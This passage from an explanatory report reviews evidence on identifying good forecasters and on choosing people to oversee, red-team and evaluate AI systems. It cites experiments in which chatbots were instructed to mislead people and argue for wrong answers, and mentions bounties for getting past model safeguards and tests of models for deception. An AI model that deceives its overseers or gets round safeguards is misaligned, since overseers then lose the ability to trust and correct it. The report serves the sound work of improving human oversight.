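The text score might also have reflected outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015 that were in GPT-4o's training data. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to a newer study, whose questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The text score did nearly as well as before, with correlations of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

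Human ratings did better in the newer study. They correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the text score, but were still behind it for the accuracy of forecasters (0.33). So human readers are not always worse than a computer at judging an explanation. They favoured long explanations in both studies, though, with a strong correlation between length and rating in the newer one (0.53).

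People who wrote longer explanations on average were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.30). But if Ruth writes a long explanation for one forecast and a short one for another, her interviewers have no reason to trust the first forecast more.

### A one-hour test

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, set out to identify good forecasters without a months-long tournament. Their one-hour test combines reasoning tasks with forecasts of real events. Scores explained 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. At that level, the person with the higher score would be the better forecaster in 83% of random pairs.

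Two skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. One is sensitivity to base rates, which means giving enough weight to how common something is. In the earlier example about Iraq, the base rate was the 4% of countries that had nuclear weapons.

The other is Bayesian reasoning, or changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose one bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws a red chip, puts it back and draws red again. By the same rule as in Ruth's calculation about the tutoring project, the chance that this is the mostly red bag is

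0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.84

A forecaster faces the same kind of problem when a news story makes an event somewhat more likely, though without knowing the exact numbers.

People who scored in the top 20% on the test made forecasts about as accurate as those of superforecasters. Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who considered only the top quarter would miss a third of them.

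### What the tasks contribute

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used data from the same project to look at the reasoning tasks separately. The full set gave 20 scores, from tasks such as completing number series and visual patterns, reading graphs, and solving problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Two of the scores measured denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer 8 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 because eight is more than one.

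The scores all measured performance, and none came from a questionnaire on thinking style, so the study can't show how much a question about open-mindedness would have added.

In a first study of 170 people, combined scores on the tasks correlated at −0.71 with forecasting error, so people who did better tended to make smaller errors. In a second study of 1,194 people, the correlation was −0.67. Squaring these correlations shows that the tasks explained roughly half of the variance in accuracy. Much of the rest of the 75% probably comes from the real forecasts in the one-hour test, which work like a very short track record. Those forecasts take minutes to make, but nobody can score them until the outcomes are known.

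These correlations are far higher than the 0.22 to 0.27 for cognitive ability in the Good Judgment Project. The larger number of tests explains part of the difference. The 170 people in the first study also came from Facebook and probably varied more in ability than the tournament volunteers, who all had degrees.

The choice of forecasting questions may also have helped the tests predict accuracy. All the questions were about the future value of a series of numbers, and several of the tests also involve continuing a series or reading a graph. Anyone who clicked through without paying attention would also have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts. The tests may therefore predict less well among motivated applicants, or on questions such as whether a government will fall.

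### Fitting the test to the person

The full set of tasks took about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues found that scores on a 17-minute selection still had a correlation of −0.61 with forecasting error, and scores on a 38-minute selection reached −0.67.

They also designed an adaptive version. Everyone starts with the task that is most informative about an average person. After each task, the computer estimates the person's ability from their results so far and picks the task that should reveal most about someone at that level. A hard task reveals little about a person who has failed several easier ones, because they will probably fail it too.

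Merkle and colleagues tested this by replaying the results of 146 people who had already done every task. The denominator neglect task came first, and it alone correlated above 0.5 with accuracy. After about an hour, further tasks added almost nothing. Most people got the tasks in a similar order, so giving everyone the same short list would probably work nearly as well.

Like the text score, the tasks were more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones, so both methods are better suited to ruling people out than to choosing among good candidates.

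### A small study that favours humility

However, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, found that a questionnaire on intellectual humility predicted accuracy better than ability tests did. Among 35 people who forecast without AI help, humility correlated at −0.66 with the Brier score, compared with about −0.45 for the tests.

With so few people, the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to −0.8 for humility and from −0.1 to −0.7 for ability, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Participants also discussed the questions in teams of three, so their forecasts were not independent. Their scores varied surprisingly little for people who had each answered only ten questions, and Ming excluded one participant from the main study for a negative Brier score, which is impossible. In the groups that used AI, the correlation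 for humility was −0.25 and not statistically reliable.

Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study. For now, they are much weaker evidence than the tournament data, in which hundreds of people answered many more questions and professed open-mindedness predicted very little.

### How each substitute can fail

Records take a long time to build, and some important questions take years to resolve. In the meantime, organisers can score forecasters by how close they are to the crowd's combined forecast, a measure that did well in the comparison by Atanasov and Himmelstein. If the crowd puts an event at 70% and Martin says 60%, his provisional score is (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01. This works only if enough other people have forecast the same question.

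A good forecasting record can also come from copying other people's forecasts. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, a public ranking that includes AI systems and a group of superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, none of the forecasters reliably beat the market price they had been shown, and 442 did worse. Someone who copied the price would therefore have looked like an excellent forecaster. Martin's 200 predictions are more convincing if he made them before a market or crowd forecast was available, or if he can show where he disagreed with one and was right.

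Applicants can practise for tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery* software lets anyone run the reasoning tasks from the one-hour test. Someone who learns to compare percentages instead of counts may stop preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 in 10, but won't necessarily get better at forecasting elections.

Explanations are probably the easiest of the three to fake. An applicant can ask a chatbot for one that cites past cases, considers the time left and avoids extreme confidence. People can also learn to write better explanations without becoming much more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters randomly assigned to training with 199 who were not. The trained forecasters wrote longer explanations, with more facts and statistical reasoning, but their accuracy was almost the same. Chang and colleagues did find that this training improved accuracy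 in larger samples, so the smaller comparison may have missed an effect. Still, the change in writing was much easier to detect than any change in accuracy.

Researchers have tested all three substitutes on questions with clear answers, such as whether an event happened by a certain date or how high a figure rose. But many judgments never get a clear answer. We may learn whether Ruth was right that a tutoring project would raise test scores, but not whether the improvement was worth the money. Karvetski and colleagues suggest adapting the text score to policy briefs and medical recommendations, but nobody knows yet whether it would work there.

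## How should people be chosen to oversee, red-team and evaluate AI systems?

Employers should choose people for these jobs mainly by scoring them on samples of the work, and treat stated values as a minor check. In recent experiments, reasoning ability and relevant experience sometimes helped people notice when an AI system was wrong. The one study that directly tested professed open-mindedness gave a result that is hard to interpret, and no study seems to have directly tested red-teamers or evaluators.

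### Three jobs and their errors

An overseer checks an AI system's output or actions while the system is in use, like a doctor who reviews an AI's reading of a scan before treating the patient. A red-teamer tries to make a system fail, for example by getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. An evaluator judges what a system can do and how dangerous it is, often from mixed evidence.

| Job | Error that matters most | How it can happen |
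|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Accepting faulty output | Trusting a fluent answer without checking it |
| Red-teamer | Missing a failure that exists | Stopping too soon, or trying only familiar attacks |
| Evaluator | Reading ambiguous results to suit a prior view or an interest | Examining unwelcome results harder than welcome ones |

Overseers can also be too suspicious. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect AI advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". An overseer who approves everything will look good if the system is usually right, even though she contributes nothing.

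*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people often accepted wrong advice from an AI and often rejected correct advice. The AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. People overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Overall, they responded appropriately on about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

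Some participants also saw explanations or a breakdown of the AI's advice, which led them to follow it more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. An employer who simply hires skeptics could have the opposite problem, with overseers who reject more output, whether it is faulty or sound.

### Do people who enjoy thinking catch more AI errors?

The clearest evidence is about need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem. About two thirds could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

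People without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80% of the time.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire on need for cognition and took a two-minute intelligence test. People who scored higher on either one gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. If one person had a 30% chance of solving such a problem, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition would have about a 44% chance, and someone who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence would have about a 46% chance.

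However, people who enjoyed thinking did better at least partly because they consulted the chatbot less. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers, though people with higher intelligence scores were. This matters for overseers because their job is to read the output.

Even the result for intelligence is uncertain. In a second experiment with 485 people, neither measure reliably predicted how often they followed the chatbot. But this analysis combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so it could have missed a difference in how well people told them apart.

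Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, and in the second they followed its answers more in general. Similarly, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that how often people chose to use AI on a task was reliably linked to a favourable attitude to AI, but not to need for cognition.

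Employers may learn more about potential overseers by asking them about AI than by asking about thinking in general. But applicants can easily guess which answer the employer wants, and someone who distrusts all AI output may reject good work along with bad.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people resist an AI that argues back. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the three experiments that measured need for cognition, the adviser was usually a chatbot the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

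The adviser's chance of persuading a participant fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra standard deviation of need for cognition. This result was borderline after correcting for the ten traits tested, but the link between need for cognition and how far people's confidence shifted remained reliable. People who enjoy thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which is useful in an overseer only if they resist bad advice more than good. The analysis combined good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether they do.

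### A result that may be backwards

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested actively open-minded thinking (AOT) directly. They had 214 people in the UK and the US review an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the draft. Participants wrote feedback on each draft, which was checked for whether they had found the error or correctly found none.

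Before starting, everyone filled in the 13-item AOT questionnaire that Stanovich and Toplak recommend. Taken at face value, the results show that the odds of a correct review were 28% lower for each one-unit increase in AOT score, on the scale used in the analysis.

But the analysis may have the outcome backwards. Participants who had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan before giving feedback were the most accurate of four groups in the raw figures, but the statistical model ranks them last. The raw figures also show people doing worse on tasks with planted errors, while the model shows them doing better. If the researchers coded correct reviews as incorrect and vice versa, people with high AOT scores were better at the job. The study can't count as evidence for either view until someone checks the coding.

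Another of its findings doesn't have this problem. Participants rated how ready each draft was, then answered questions about the plan or, in the comparison group, just clicked a button, and then rated the draft again. People with higher AOT scores were less likely to change their rating. This may not conflict with their stated view that beliefs should change with evidence, since the questions offered no new evidence and high scorers may have read the draft more carefully the first time.

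A questionnaire about how people use AI might be better for choosing overseers than one about thinking in general. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduces one about AI use, but it bases its hypotheses mainly on research on critical thinking in general because evidence specific to AI was limited. Before using such a questionnaire in hiring, an employer would want to know how well its scores predict how many errors people catch.

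### Experience and self-rated skill

Jones and colleagues also asked people to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher in a subject answered more of its questions correctly on their own, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

Relevant work experience seems to help people somewhat in spotting an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI labelled an example wrongly and gave no explanation, even the tutors got it wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the online workers. When the AI also explained its reasoning in text, there was no reliable difference between the groups.

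People who work with AI may also misjudge how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They overestimated their scores by about four problems on average, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. If a candidate says she is good at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, interviewers should ask for evidence.

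### Pay and feedback

Working conditions made a bigger difference than personality in some of these experiments. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment (450 people), some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they had not just become more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more.

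Jones and colleagues tested feedback separately. In one experiment, the chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations with some participants and wrong in all four with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had given confidently. The table shows how often it persuaded participants.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
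|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. People often weren't persuaded by its false claims in the earlier conversations, but they didn't conclude that the chatbot itself was unreliable. This is a problem for oversight, because in many jobs nobody finds out soon whether the AI was right.

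Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants who had learned that the chatbot was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still adopted its next answer 61% of the time on questions they had been unsure about. An overseer can sincerely say that she distrusts an AI system and still follow its suggestions.

These participants also couldn't tell why the chatbot had been wrong. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation. An overseer may therefore notice that a system is often wrong without suspecting that it is working against her.

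Professional overseers would probably do better than the participants in these experiments, who were mostly students or online workers. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues earned nothing extra for being right. But overseers also have to stay alert for months, which an hour-long experiment doesn't test.

### No direct tests of red-teamers and evaluators

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AOT, need for cognition or self-rated skill predicts how many failures a red-teamer finds. The nearest evidence comes from Haran and colleagues, who found that people with high AOT scores looked longer at screens of coloured balls before answering. If such people also search longer for weaknesses in a chatbot, they should find more. However, red-teaming also takes inventiveness and often technical skill, which the AOT questionnaire doesn't measure.

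The most relevant evidence for choosing evaluators comes from studies of politics and vaccines. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were better at telling true claims from false ones but showed about as much myside bias as anyone else. If the same is true in AI, evaluators who profess open-mindedness may be more accurate in general but still favour their own side when the evidence is unclear. The pattern may not hold for AI evaluators, because they work with detailed test results and their colleagues can check their conclusions. But many people who work on AI have strong views about its dangers, and some have careers or shares that depend on the results.

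### How well superforecasters judged AI

An employer might hope to avoid these problems by hiring people with a record of accurate forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test of whether their skill carries over to AI. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, offered incentives for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

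According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. On these, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Superforecasters and experts also both underestimated how fast AI would progress. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. For an event that happens, a 9.7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.82, a 24.6% forecast scores 0.57, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

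These averages cover only advances that happened, which favours whoever expected the fastest progress. The AI questions also weren't independent, since one mistaken belief about the speed of progress could make all of a person's answers less accurate. So the figures don't prove that superforecasters are worse than experts at judging AI in general, though they do show that a record of forecasting mostly world politics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about a new technology. An employer would learn more from a record of forecasts about AI itself.

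Choosing between superforecasters and experts can also determine the estimate of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

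Two careful evaluators who start with views this far apart can reach very different conclusions from the same test, as Ruth and Martin did about the tutoring project. If a result is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, someone who starts at 20% should move to 71%, and someone who starts at 0.12% to only about 1.2%. A test of reasoning skill would not resolve their disagreement. The tournament doesn't show which starting point was better, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions and nobody will know the outcome for 2100 for a long time.

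### How employers choose people now

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as facial images, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't set a test of competence, so an employer could meet the requirement with a training course and never measure how many errors its overseers catch.

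Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check which date applies.

Laboratories have recruited red-teamers by their credentials and by their results. When OpenAI invited people to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it asked for expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. It also asked that applicants be "passionate about improving AI safety", which is a professed commitment. In a later programme, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a method that would reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anyone who finds such a method has shown that they can do the job, so the laboratory doesn't need a questionnaire. But if nobody finds one, the laboratory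 can't easily tell whether the safeguards are strong or the testers lacked skill.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside organisations evaluate their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has had access to some models before release, and Apollo Research has tested models from both companies for signs of deception.

Outside evaluators have less reason than a company's own staff to play down an unwelcome finding. But their independence can't correct for their existing views, which could bias a report even if the company doesn't edit it.

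### What a better test is worth

A simple calculation shows how much an employer could gain from a better way of choosing. If performance and test scores both follow a bell curve, the average person in the top tenth of scores is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected advantage on the job is then

expected gain = 1.75 × r

where r is the correlation between test scores and job performance. The table also shows how likely someone from the top tenth is to be better than the average applicant.

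| r | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 95% |

Suppose applicants would catch an average of 50 of every 100 faults, with a standard deviation of 12. Choosing the top tenth on a selection measure would raise the average to about 54 if the measure's correlation with faults caught were 0.2, and to about 65 if it were 0.7.

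This is only an illustration, because no one has established a value of r for overseeing, red-teaming or evaluating AI systems. 0.7 is roughly how well past accuracy predicts later accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and an hour of sample work would probably predict less well. 0.2 may be too high for a questionnaire.

Applicants can also fake their answers to questionnaires. If half of the top-scoring tenth had chosen the answers that sound best and were no better than average at the job, the expected gain at a correlation of 0.2 would fall from 0.35 to about 0.18 standard deviations. Finding an error is much harder to fake, as long as the applicant can't get help.

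### Test overseers with planted errors

A test for overseers could use real output from the kind of system they would check, with errors planted in some of it. It should also include plenty of correct output, or an applicant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The employer can then calculate how well each applicant tells the two apart:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty outputs that the applicant flags, and F is the share of sound outputs they flag. As in the study of news headlines, z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who flags outputs at random scores 0. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people as a group scored only about 0.3.

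Suppose Ruth and Martin each check 20 faulty outputs and 80 sound ones. Ruth flags 18 of the faulty outputs and 40 of the sound ones, for a score of 1.28. Martin flags 14 faulty and 8 sound ones, for a score of 1.81. Ruth catches more errors, and if a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, her mistakes would do less than half as much harm as his (140 units against 308).

But Martin is better at telling sound outputs from faulty ones, and he may become more suspicious if his employer tells him to. If his skill stayed the same and he flagged as many faulty outputs as Ruth, he would flag about 24 sound ones, compared with her 40, and the total cost would be 124 units. An employer should therefore consider how well people tell sound outputs from faulty ones, as well as how many errors they catch, because caution is probably easier to change than skill.

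The test needs enough faulty outputs to be reliable. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch from 6 to 14 out of 20 by luck. The test also works better if the planted errors resemble those the system makes, since a person who spots invented quotations may still miss a faulty calculation.

After hiring overseers, the employer can keep planting occasional errors in the AI's output and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would give overseers the feedback that helped so much in the experiments, and show whether their attention drifts. Someone has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the output.

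### Test red-teamers and evaluators on different tasks

An employer could give red-team candidates a practice system with several hidden weaknesses and a fixed amount of time to find them. The employer would record how many weaknesses each candidate finds and how serious they are, and could also check whether the candidate tries new approaches after the first ones fail. When choosing a team, the employer could also compare which weaknesses each person found, because two people who find the same five add less than two who each find a different five.

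Evaluators could make dated predictions about upcoming AI tests, such as whether a model will complete at least half of a set of programming tasks. Everyone should answer the same questions before seeing anyone else's forecasts, so that nobody can copy answers or choose only easy questions. In the forecasting competition that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, past performance predicted accuracy better than intake tests did after only 20 questions had closed. Many AI tests give results within days, so evaluators could build a track record quickly.

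An employer could test whether applicants treat both sides alike, which predictions don't show, by asking them to grade the methods of several short studies. Some studies would find that a model is dangerous and others that it is safe. All would be equally well designed, and different applicants would see the same methods with opposite results. Each applicant's score would be noisy because it depends on the difference between two sets of grades, so a short test would be more useful for measuring the bias of a whole panel than of one applicant.

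Panels should include people who start from different views about AI risk. Before seeing the results, each member can write down a probability and say which findings would change it. The final report can show the range of opinions as well as the average, and readers can see whether the evidence brought the members' views closer together. This makes it harder for an organisation to get the answer it wants by choosing people who already agree with it, though it doesn't show who is right.

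Employers should also ask evaluators to declare their interests, such as shares, research grants, past jobs and public statements about the system, and then decide what to do about them. Asking evaluators whether an interest affects their judgment is much less useful, since people are poor at noticing their own biases.

### Why keep asking about values?

Asking applicants about their values is easy, and it may identify a few who are clearly unsuitable. Most applicants know that they should praise evidence and open-mindedness, so that praise reveals little about them. A bad answer, such as that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness, is more informative because the applicant had every reason to give a good one.

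People with higher AOT scores also tend to be better at telling true claims from false ones, which would be useful in all three jobs. That link may be enough to justify a short AOT questionnaire when an employer has thousands of applicants and can't give everyone a work-sample test, provided the employer rejects only the lowest scorers.

The questions should be about opinions rather than beliefs, so that religious applicants don't lose points for their faith. Interviewers can also ask for evidence they can check, such as a correction the applicant published to one of their own reports, or a public prediction that went wrong and what the applicant wrote afterwards.
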